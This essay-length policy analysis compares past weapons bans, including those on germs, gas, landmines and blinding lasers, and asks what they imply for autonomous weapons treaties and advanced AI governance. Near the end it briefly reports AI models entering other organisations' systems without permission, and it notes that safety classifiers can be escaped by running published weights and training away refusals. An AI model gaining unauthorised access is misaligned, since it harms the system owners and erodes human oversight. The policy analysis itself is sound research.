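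In August 2026, *Science* published work in which Samuel King and colleagues used generative AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked. A mixture of the new viruses overcame bacteria that had become resistant to a natural one, so the method may lead to treatments for infections that antibiotics no longer cure. In the same issue, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke called the work promising but warned that the governance needed to steer it safely did not yet exist, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire.

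King and colleagues chose viruses that do not infect people, which is some evidence that self-restraint works among scientists who publish openly. Inglesby and Hanke warn about researchers who might choose differently. The American policy issued a few weeks before their warning would not necessarily stop such researchers. It allows federally funded scientists to design new biological agents on a computer, unless a foreign institution or person of concern is involved. Its restrictions apply when the scientists propose to make an agent. The White House has promised only to convene a group to monitor the use of AI in biology.

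There is a reasonable case for restricting the production of biological agents but not their design. A design on a computer cannot infect anyone, and a ban on designing agents would also hold back vaccines and other medicines. But allowing design means relying more on suppliers to screen DNA orders, and Gammack warns that their databases are least reliable for AI-designed sequences unlike anything in nature.

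## Conditions under which weapons norms held or failed

The bans on biological and chemical weapons have survived secret programmes and attacks that went almost unpunished. Between the world wars, governments tried to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, but those limits collapsed soon after the Second World War began. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares attempts to control weapons from antiquity to the present to find out why some worked.

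They first ask whether states want a limit, which depends on how the weapon's military value compares with how horrible it seems. A weapon may seem horrible because it is cruel, indiscriminate or a threat to the political order. They then ask whether the limit is feasible. It is more likely to work if it is clear, if armies can obey it in practice, if states can see whether others comply, and if only a few states have to agree.

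Scharre and Lamberth argue that whether a weapons norm holds depends most on the weapon's military value and hardly at all on the norm's legal form. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, yet they have kept to informal arrangements such as the Australia Group's export controls. Scharre and Lamberth also argue that fear of enemy reprisal, rather than international disapproval, restrains armies during war.

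The history of the biological and chemical bans suggests further conditions, such as the consent of industry and a great power's decision to give up the weapon first. The table compares six weapons on nine conditions. The entries on military value are the most open to dispute, because a weapon's value depends on who is fighting whom.

| Weapon and outcome | Low military value | Substitute in hand | Clear line | Ban before deployment | Renounced by a great power | Detectable violations | Industry consent | Organised advocates | Punished breaches |
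|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons: mostly held | Disputed | Yes, for nuclear powers | Yes, except in defensive research | Partly | Yes, United States in 1969 | Rarely | Not to inspections | Yes, mainly scientists | Hardly ever |
| Chemical weapons: mostly held, with serious breaches | Low against protected troops | Yes, for strong armies | Yes, except for tear gas | In 1899, but not in 1925 or 1993 | First use only, before the 1993 treaty talks | Often | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, weakly |
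| Blinding lasers: held | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, United States in 1995 | Use, yes | Little at stake | Yes | No confirmed breach |
| Landmines: held among members, now weakening | No | Yes, for rich armies | Yes, with exceptions in the definitions | No | No | Mostly | Little at stake | Yes, a worldwide campaign | Rarely |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships: failed | No | No, for Germany | No | Rules older than the weapon | No | Yes | Not needed | Mostly governments | Yes, in 1917 |
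| Bombing of cities: failed | Lower than planners believed | No, for Britain | No | In 1899, but not later | No | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Only by retaliation |

### Why two limits failed and the ban on gas held

Violations were easiest to detect for the two norms that failed, the limits on submarine warfare and on bombing cities, because nobody can hide a torpedoed liner or a burning city. The limit on submarine warfare failed because submarines could hardly obey it. Maritime law required a warship to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to see the crew to safety. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for the merchant ship's crew.

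German submarines mostly followed the rules at the start of the First World War. But Britain had armed its merchant ships and told their captains to fire on submarines that pursued them, which made surfacing even more dangerous. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone, and in May one of its submarines sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people. After Germany resumed unrestricted attacks in early 1917, the United States entered the war against it, a far heavier penalty than Iraq or Syria faced for using gas.

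The rule against unrestricted submarine warfare did not hold. Governments reaffirmed the old requirements in 1930 and 1936 without making them any easier to follow. Germany again ordered its submarines to comply in September 1939 but relaxed the order within weeks. The United States had entered the First World War partly over unrestricted submarine attacks, yet it ordered the same kind of warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

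The failure to protect cities is harder to explain, because both Britain and Germany wanted restraint and bombing achieved much less than its advocates had promised. The proposed rules were weak because they allowed some bombing. The 1923 draft, which governments never adopted, permitted attacks on military targets but forbade attacks meant to terrorise civilians. Factories and railway stations were in cities, and bombs often missed, so people on the ground could not tell which kind of attack they were under.

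When war broke out in 1939, President Roosevelt asked the warring countries not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that the city had defences. It was more careful with Britain, which could retaliate. On 24 August 1940, German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in response, Hitler responded with the Blitz, and each side believed it was retaliating.

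The same governments, in the same war, did not use gas against each other. Scharre and Lamberth explain this with an idea from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied how enemies cooperate without talking. Both sides can recognise a limit of "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. Nobody could mistake a gas attack for a navigation error. Leaders also had closer control over gas, which they kept in central stores, than over bomber crews, who had to make their own decisions at night.

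This is the best evidence that a clear line matters, because the two cases were alike in so many other ways. The evidence is imperfect because armies had learned in the First World War that gas seldom decided battles, but they had no comparable experience of heavy bombing.

### The bans that held

The 1995 treaty ban on blinding lasers met nearly every condition. It covers lasers designed to blind people permanently, and governments adopted it before armies relied on them. Scharre and Lamberth admit that it is not obvious why blinding a soldier should be worse than killing one. The ban has held, but armies gave up little, since soldiers may still use "dazzlers", which blind an enemy temporarily. Its success is therefore weak evidence about harder cases.

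Landmines are the more surprising success. Armies around the world used them, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which a person's presence sets off. Even so, 122 countries signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Campaigners had drawn attention to the civilians whom mines kill and maim long after a war ends. The drafters also made the ban look simpler than it was. States promised never to use anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", but the treaty's definitions excluded anti-vehicle mines. Scharre and Lamberth suspect the drafters knew an absolute prohibition would stigmatise mines more effectively.

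The ban on biological weapons is weakest on detection and punishment. Tristan Volpe, a contributor to the collection by Bertherat and colleagues, places biotechnology in a "dead zone" for verified agreements, because it is deeply embedded in the civilian economy and its military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. A ban with such weak enforcement could last only if most states had little wish to break it. Sceptics think this lack of interest fully explains why the ban has lasted.

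### Do states ban only useless weapons?

Sceptics argue that governments put their own security first and so give up only weapons of little military value. They add that the weapons under lasting bans already had little value before they were banned. If this is true, the bans have prevented almost nothing.

The first premise has exceptions. In 1899 governments banned bullets that expand inside the body. Police still use these bullets because they stop an attacker more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. But armies have largely kept to the ban for more than a century. In 1922 five naval powers capped their fleets of battleships and aircraft carriers, and the limits lasted 14 years. But the naval agreement only limited the number and size of ships, and an army with ordinary bullets can fight nearly as well as one with expanding bullets.

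These examples are consistent with a weaker version of the premise that states give up only useless weapons: states resist giving up a weapon that can do something no other weapon can. Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, two legal scholars whose work Scharre and Lamberth build on, both find this resistance. Both also treat a weapon's effectiveness as perhaps the most important influence on whether a limit succeeds.

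The second premise is doubtful for biological weapons. In 1964 the United States held 20 night-time trials over the Pacific, with caged monkeys as targets. Jonathan Tucker concludes in Issues in Science and Technology that the trials showed that attacks on the populations of whole cities were feasible. The historian Ed Regis, whose book Tucker was reviewing, still calls germs "exceedingly poor weapons" because they work silently and slowly and do not shock an enemy into surrender. Tucker replies that an invisible threat may be more frightening. Regis rejects another common explanation, that germs depend too much on the weather. He points out that gas does too, yet armies used it heavily in the First World War.

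Tucker and Regis partly answer different questions. The trials tested whether germs would reach and infect their targets, but they could not show whether a general could plan a battle around an illness that takes days to appear, which was what troubled Nixon's advisers. Biological weapons may therefore have been effective at killing people but of little use to the American army.

The Soviet investment also counts against the claim that biological weapons were useless, but only weakly. *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021) reports that the Soviet biological programme employed 65,000 people at its peak, compared with about 3,400 in the American one. A large budget shows only that leaders believed in a weapon or had been persuaded to pay for it, and Soviet scientists had lobbied hard for biological weapons. Most other governments invested little. Iraq's biological programme,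 for example, had around 100 staff, while its nuclear programme had several thousand. According to Poor Toulabi, only the American and Soviet biological programmes aimed to kill on the scale of nuclear weapons and had the means to do so.

Armies make weapons useful through years of trials, training and planning. A weapon's value is therefore not fixed, contrary to the third premise, and a ban can affect that value as well as reflect it. The American biological programme had taken 25 years to reach what Tucker calls fruition when Nixon ended it. After 1975 no party to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) could openly do such work. If germ weapons look unpromising to generals today, one reason may be that the ban stopped most armies from improving them.

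This reply has limits. American officials judged germ weapons to be of little use in 1969, before the BWC existed, so the treaty preserved an existing judgement. The sceptics have better evidence on gas. Once the 1899 ban had collapsed, armies were free to experiment, and they fired 66 million gas shells during the First World War. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than one percent of the war's dead. Armies learned in combat that gas worked poorly against soldiers with masks, and no ban had caused that weakness.

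Landmines contradict the second premise, since armies had found them useful for decades. A rich army could, however, buy other weapons to replace them. The sceptical argument is most convincing as the claim that a ban rarely lasts when governments believe they need the weapon and have no good replacement. On that view, bans can still affect weapons of modest or uncertain value, because they influence whether anyone spends decades improving them.

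### What happened to the landmine ban when the threat rose

Russia's invasion of Ukraine tested this version of the argument. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, announced that they would leave the Ottawa treaty, citing security. Withdrawal takes effect six months after a state gives notice. Lithuania had left by 27 December 2025 and Finland by 10 January 2026, according to UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* (2026). Poland followed on 20 February.

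Now that they are free to acquire mines, Lithuania plans to spend hundreds of millions of euros buying and producing them, and Finland plans to acquire a million. Overton (2026), in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, describes the Finnish plan as a serious danger to civilians.

*Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?"), a study by Sweden's defence research agency, FOI, examines why Finland changed its position on landmines. It finds that political changes in Finland and the United States contributed, as did Finland's population and economy, but that the most important cause was a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the fighting in Ukraine. Mines had hardly changed since Finland joined the treaty in 2012, but Finnish planners now expected a kind of attack that they thought mines would help defend against.

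This supports the sceptics, but the threat did not affect every state or every treaty in the same way. Norway also borders Russia, and said in 2025 that it would stay in the landmine treaty. None of the five states that left that treaty has left the bans on biological or chemical weapons. Easier exit from the landmine treaty cannot explain the difference, because the BWC requires only three months' notice. Finke cites an analysis of 86 international agreements in which even four months' notice fell in the lowest third.

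Military value could explain why some countries have left the treaty banning landmines but none has left the treaty banning germ weapons. Mines can slow an invading army, while disease would be a poor way to hold a border. Stigma could also explain it. A government can tell voters that it needs mines to stop Russian infantry, but a plan to spread disease would be much harder to defend. The withdrawals are consistent with both explanations, because germ weapons are both less useful at a border and more disgraceful than mines.

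The five governments gave notice and left openly, so they treated the treaty as binding until they left. Ukraine went further and declared its obligations suspended until the war ends. Global Rift reports that legal experts, the UN and Canada reject the suspension because the treaty does not permit it. The ban is losing members while mines are doing more harm. Global Rift also reports that mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020.

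### Statistical studies of who pursues the weapons

A few well-known cases can mislead, so some researchers have studied all countries. *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?* (Horowitz and Narang, 2014) examines whether states treat chemical and biological weapons as substitutes for nuclear ones. It records whether each country was pursuing or already had each type of weapon in each year from 1945 to 2000. It counts 33 states that had pursued chemical weapons and 31 that had possessed them, compared with 16 and 11 for biological weapons.

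Horowitz and Narang then estimated what made a state that had not yet started a programme more or less likely to start one in a given year. States that were pursuing nuclear weapons were about five times as likely as others to start pursuing chemical ones. States that already had nuclear weapons hardly ever started a chemical or biological programme. This seemed to show that states lose interest in chemical and biological weapons once they have nuclear weapons as a substitute.

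Poor Toulabi re-examined the data and found serious errors. Many entries relied on allegations by the American government, or on lists that repeated them. For example, Horowitz and Narang recorded Iraq as having chemical weapons until 2000, although according to one of their sources Iraq had destroyed its stockpile in 1991. A new dataset, covering 1946 to 2010, has far fewer programmes. It lists 17 states that pursued chemical weapons and 18 that possessed them, and 10 states that pursued biological weapons and 6 that possessed them.

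The apparent effect of nuclear weapons also had a simpler explanation. In Horowitz and Narang's data, every nuclear power had acquired chemical weapons before nuclear ones, so it could not start a chemical programme afterwards. Many kept their chemical weapons for years. When Poor Toulabi repeated the analysis with the new data, having nuclear weapons made no statistically significant difference to whether a state started a chemical or biological programme.

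The new analysis offers some support for the idea that states are less likely to seek biological weapons when they have a substitute. In any given year, states with a nuclear-armed ally were about 60 percent less likely than others to start pursuing biological weapons. An ally's protection may have made a deterrent of their own seem unnecessary.

It also found that treaties matter, which Horowitz and Narang had not. Parties to the BWC were about 80 percent less likely to start a biological programme, and parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) were about 90 percent less likely to start a chemical one. These figures seem to contradict Scharre and Lamberth's view that legal form hardly matters. But governments that do not want a weapon are the most willing to sign a treaty against it, so membership may reflect restraint that already existed.

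The figures also rest on very few events. Poor Toulabi finds no state that started or acquired chemical weapons after the 1980s, and the CWC did not open for signature until 1993. Only three biological programmes in the dataset, those of Rhodesia, South Africa and Iraq, began after the BWC took effect in 1975. Of the three states, only South Africa was a party to the treaty at the time. One or two more programmes could change the result considerably.

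Because single factors explained so little, Poor Toulabi also looked for combinations of conditions that led governments to the same decision. Foreign threats usually mattered only in combination with other factors, while serious domestic unrest was enough by itself to explain some decisions to acquire biological weapons. Joining the CWC was also enough to explain why some states ended chemical weapons programmes, but this is nearly true by definition because the treaty requires its members to end them.

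### Which conditions look necessary

With six weapons and nine conditions, a pattern could easily arise by chance. The cases are also not independent, because the two failures happened in the same war and the biological and chemical treaties both grew out of the Geneva Protocol.

Even so, a single ban that held without a condition shows that the condition is not necessary. The biological weapons ban held without reliable detection or punishment. Members of the landmine treaty kept to it for many years, although no great power had renounced landmines and the weapons had been deployed before the ban.

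A single failure can also show that a condition is not enough for a norm to hold. Violations of the submarine rules were obvious, and one helped bring the United States into a war, but the rules still failed. Public horror at the bombing of cities was intense before 1939, but it did not prevent the bombing that followed. The 1899 ban on gas shells came before anyone had used them in battle, yet it failed in 1915, when armies stuck in the trenches did not yet know how little gas would achieve.

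Two conditions are present in every success and missing from both failures. The limit was clear enough for enemies to recognise without discussion, and the strongest states bound by it believed they could manage without the weapon, either because it had little effect or because something else could do the same job. Both conditions look necessary, though six cases are too few to prove it. The comparison between gas and bombing gives some independent support for the first condition, and the landmine withdrawals give some for the second.

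The remaining conditions seem to help by making one of these two easier to meet or maintain. Advocates can persuade a government that it does not need a weapon, as American scientists did over toxins in 1970. Inspections can reassure it that a rival is not gaining an advantage, and the chemical industry's consent made such inspections possible. But a government may stop believing that it can manage without a weapon, as Finland did with landmines after little more than a decade.

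## Attempts to build norms and treaties for AI

Like campaigners against biological and chemical weapons, campaigners for limits on AI have lobbied governments, tried to make certain weapons shameful and asked for treaties. They have made the most progress on autonomous weapons, which diplomats have discussed in Geneva since 2014. Efforts to limit advanced AI itself are newer and have so far produced only voluntary commitments.

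### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects a target and attacks without further approval. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, when or where. A drone whose pilot chooses each target by remote control is not an autonomous weapon. Autonomous weapons do not have to use AI, and some defensive systems have engaged targets without it for decades.

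Scientists took up the issue of autonomous weapons before governments did. A group of academics formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, and Human Rights Watch followed in 2012 with its report *Losing Humanity*. On 23 April 2013 more than twenty organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to Robohub. They wanted a ban on developing, producing and using these weapons before armies came to rely on them. By 2020 the campaign had 160 member organisations in 66 countries (Rosert and Sauer, 2020, *How (not) to stop the killer robots*).

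*Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer 2016) describes a 2015 open letter in which more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers warned of a "military AI arms race". The signatories compared themselves to biologists and chemists, most of whom had no wish to build weapons and had supported treaties against them. In 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies appealed to the diplomats in Geneva. In 2018 thousands of researchers, including the founders of the AI company DeepMind, pledged not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. Like the influenza researchers' pause, the pledge covered only those who signed it, so armies could hire other engineers.

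Rosert and Sauer report that governments almost unanimously credit the campaign with bringing the issue to the UN. But the campaigners had a harder task than Meselson, who only had to persuade a few officials in one country to give up a weapon its generals had little interest in.

### Why the landmine campaign was a poor model

Rosert and Sauer argue that the campaign against autonomous weapons copied earlier successes too closely. The campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines had the simple messages that blinding is cruel and that mines maim civilians. They could show photographs of people who had lost limbs or describe an injury anyone could imagine. Autonomy, however, is a function that engineers can add in varying degrees to almost any weapon. A drone that picks its own targets may look just like one with a remote pilot, and its victims have no characteristic wounds.

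The phrase "killer robots" attracted attention but made autonomous weapons sound like science fiction, so opponents of a ban could call the talks premature. The campaign's main legal argument, that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, was also risky. It worked against landmines, which explode under anyone who steps on them. But engineers may improve autonomous weapons until they make this distinction as well as human operators do, and the argument would then favour the weapons.

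Rosert and Sauer recommended three changes:

- Campaigners should argue that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity, an objection that does not depend on how accurate the machine is.
- They should ask for a rule requiring meaningful human control over all weapons, not a ban on one category of weapon.
- They should press for majority voting in the existing talks before trying to negotiate elsewhere, because only 30 states then supported a ban and no influential state was leading them.

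Campaigners have since adopted much of the advice on substance. In November 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026) and two partner groups asked for a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, made the dignity argument, saying machines "must never" hold the power of life and death over people. Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* also quotes the Secretary-General, António Guterres, calling these systems "merciless weapons".

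This language has not created a stigma strong enough to outweigh the weapons' military advantages. Autonomous weapons need fewer people, can react faster than a human operator and work without a communication link. Past limits on weapons held when they drew a line that enemies could recognise and the states they bound believed they could manage without the weapon. Autonomous weapons meet neither condition. A rule requiring human control would be clearer than a ban on "killer robots", but soldiers under attack could not tell whether a person had approved the strike.

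### The talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980 restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, one of which bans blinding lasers. The United States first opposed that ban, then adopted a national policy against using the lasers and became a leading supporter. No major military power has changed its position on autonomous weapons in the same way.

The CCW's members held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017 with a mandate to discuss the subject but not to prepare negotiations. At the 2021 review conference, the members agreed to keep talking. Newstes' *В ООН прервали переговоры о регулировании автономного оружия* (2021) reported that Russia, India and the United States were among the countries that doubted the need for a new treaty.

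In September 2026, the experts agreed on possible elements of an instrument but left its legal status open. Løvold, whose organisation Lex International campaigns for a treaty, calls their report heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). In October, 163 states called for negotiations through a resolution in a General Assembly committee, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

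The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, also chairs the working group on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). He told reporters that "diplomats are very slow," according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

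About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Cyprus Mail, *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, 2026). The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so the majority could not outvote the opponents. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and its procedural objections forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Løvold followed the wording as it changed in private talks.

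| When | What the text would have had states do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force undecided |
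| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia objected to the word "negotiate" to the end. Its chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberately obstructing the talks but said the American delegates had looked for a text everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which retells a report in *The Guardian*. Even if Russia had been more flexible, the talks might not have produced a treaty mandate, because the United States also opposed binding rules.

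The agreement gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". But any party can block it again in 2028, and until then the agreement obliges states only to keep working on a text.

Supporters could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as states did over landmines. In those talks, only states that supported a ban had full voting rights, and they could decide by a two-thirds majority. Rosert and Sauer thought in 2020 that too few states supported a treaty on autonomous weapons for this to work, but the number has since roughly tripled. Their alternative, majority voting within the CCW, looks less promising after November. The convention does not strictly require consensus, but Russia would presumably resist losing its veto. A separate treaty would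 be easier to conclude, though the main producers would probably stay out. Members might also leave if they came to need the weapons, as Finland left the landmine treaty.

### Appeals on advanced AI

The appeals on advanced AI concern systems that companies build mainly for civilian use. On 22 September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the methods behind present systems, and some employees of leading AI companies. The Global Call asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, what people must never use it for, and how to enforce those limits. It suggested examples, such as a ban on giving AI control of nuclear weapons, but left governments to choose the limits.

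A month later the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. It called for a ban on developing such AI until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. More than 100,000 people later added their names, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

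Like the 2025 statement on mirror life, the AI statement puts the burden of proof on developers. But its signatories faced much more opposition, because several companies were openly trying to build superintelligence.

Neither appeal has achieved its main demand. On 23 November 2026, five weeks before the red-lines deadline, Guterres was still asking governments to begin discussing a common framework. The appeals may have helped to put the subject on governments' agendas. In September 2026, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany and South Africa, proposed exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reached certain levels of capability. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) quotes them citing recent cases of AI systems gaining unauthorised access to real systems. Those incidents probably influenced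 governments more than the appeals did. On the day of the proposal, Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

That September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX also called for slower development, while those of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*. But there is little sign of a stigma against building advanced AI. Trump told technology executives at a White House ceremony that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", whereas governments that made germ weapons after 1975 hid them.

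### Commitments by states and companies

Researchers have drafted treaties on advanced AI, but the main commitments so far are voluntary.

| Commitment | Who made it | What they promised | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by the board | Microsoft, AMD and Palantir, whose chiefs attended; all foreign developers |
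| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six states and ten companies at first | Shared testing methods, incident warnings and independent evaluation | The United States, China, Google and Meta |
| Guterres's call, 23 November 2026 | The Secretary-General alone | Nothing yet; he asked states for a framework by 2027 | No state has committed itself by joining |

#### The White House Accord

The White House Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the companies' controls are to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic had recently disclosed four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that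 OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents during testing.

Under the accord, the six companies will set standards and best practices at regular meetings, so they will help decide what their own outside auditors should expect of them.

Unlike the BWC's yearly forms, the auditors could find problems that a company had missed or ignored. But each company hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of its board. The signatories accepted that governments might later turn these steps into law.

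#### The Paris Call

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway were the first states to sign the Paris Call. The companies that signed included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting that launched it, but Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) does not list them among the first signatories.

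ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) gives the fullest account of the promises. Developers of the most advanced models are to publish known risks, let qualified outsiders test the models and have a way to shut them down. The tests are to focus especially on biological, chemical and nuclear misuse, hacking and loss of control. The signatories are to put non-sensitive results in a public repository. Governments are to give whistleblowers confidential channels and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

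Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the declaration's contents but told Global News that such promises fail without regulators to follow them up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). Two weeks after the launch, French President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. He suggested enforcing the principles by making access to markets depend on accepting them (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

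Trade restrictions on countries outside the Chemical Weapons Convention gave American manufacturers a reason to lobby for ratification. A similar condition in an AI treaty might persuade Google and Meta to support it, since they sell to the public in most signatory countries. The condition would have less effect on a developer that did not need those markets, and the US government might treat it as a trade barrier.

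#### Guterres's call for a framework

Guterres made his appeal at a summit in Barbados organised by the UN and the host government. He suggested starting with shared safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for independent oversight. He also warned that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon was concentrated in two countries and a few companies. This could make an agreement simpler, since few parties would have to accept it, but a framework without either country would achieve little. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

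### Company safeguards against biological misuse

Leading companies had begun restricting their models' help with biological weapons before these agreements. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Separate programs called classifiers check users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic also tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, since a thief could run a stolen copy without the classifiers. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent that July, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

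The companies acted before they had proof of danger, but their safeguards face the same dual-use problem as the BWC. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question for different purposes, and a classifier evaluates only the wording. A stricter classifier blocks more dangerous requests but also hampers legitimate work. Companies can make exceptions for researchers they have vetted, much as DNA suppliers check their customers.

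Each company writes its own policy and can change it, but outside rules have begun to cover the same risks. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 lists chemical and biological weapons among these risks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses the code must still follow the law and show in some other way that it complies.

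These safeguards work best when a company runs the model on its own computers. If a developer publishes the weights, users can run the model without the classifiers and train it further to undo its refusals. One company's safeguards therefore offer limited protection while a comparable model is available without them, and DNA suppliers may have to stop orders from people whom no AI company could have refused to help.

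## Whether the biological precedent carries over to advanced AI

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks biologists have set an example for other sciences. In 2019 he told Matthew Meselson, in their Future of Life Institute interview, that biology could have given the world cheap weapons on the black market but had become known for cures instead. He hoped for a similar stigma against autonomous weapons. Extended to advanced AI, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

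1. Biology and AI are both dual-use.
2. A leading power gains if a cheap and dangerous capability does not spread.
3. Scientists have the standing to warn governments about their own field.
4. A stigma can form before a disaster happens.
5. The means that restrained biological weapons could therefore restrain the misuse of AI.

Analogies can be useful even when the two cases differ substantially. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many used that history to find concepts, to learn from failed policies or to show that governments had once seriously considered radical proposals. These uses don't require a close resemblance, but concluding that the same methods could work again requires the cases to be alike, at least in whatever made those methods work the first time.

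### Dual use without a separate weapon

The first premise is true but supports the argument less than it seems to. Governments could ban germ weapons without restricting the rest of biology because few armies wanted the weapons and medicine did not need them. Advanced AI is harder to divide this way because the same model may write software, analyse intelligence and suggest targets. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) lists military uses ranging from command and control to office work. A state that gave up advanced AI would lose all these uses and the commercial benefits.

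Meselson himself was cautious about extending the precedent. He told Tegmark that he had not thought enough about autonomous weapons to have a real opinion, but that they might be harder to stop than biological weapons. He said that poison and disease are a break from ordinary fighting, while drones continue a progression from fists to stones, arrows and bullets. Advanced AI presents a similar difficulty, because each model is usually somewhat more capable than the last and there is no obvious point at which developers should stop.

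A ban on using AI to make biological weapons avoids this problem because it covers only weapons that nearly all states have already renounced. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hoped that the American and Chinese presidents would agree to one in September 2026. In remarks quoted in a hostile blog post, A Plebe's Site's *Silly* (2026), he expected a speed limit on AI progress to be much harder to agree on because of AI's military value. The narrower ban would change little in law because the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) already covers biological weapons however a state designs them. A new agreement would therefore be useful mainly if it set rules for AI companies.

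### Who wants to keep the capability

Meselson's best argument in the 1960s was that a rich country should not develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Tegmark pointed out that advocates of autonomous weapons praise them for being cheap, which on Meselson's reasoning counts against them. The argument fits advanced AI only in part, because training a leading model is very expensive but copying a finished one costs almost nothing. The leading countries therefore have good reason to stop others from stealing their models or using them to make weapons.

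However, Meselson was asking the United States to give up a weapon it did not need, whereas AI's leading power wants to keep the capability while denying it to others. Rivals tend to notice the difference. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance.

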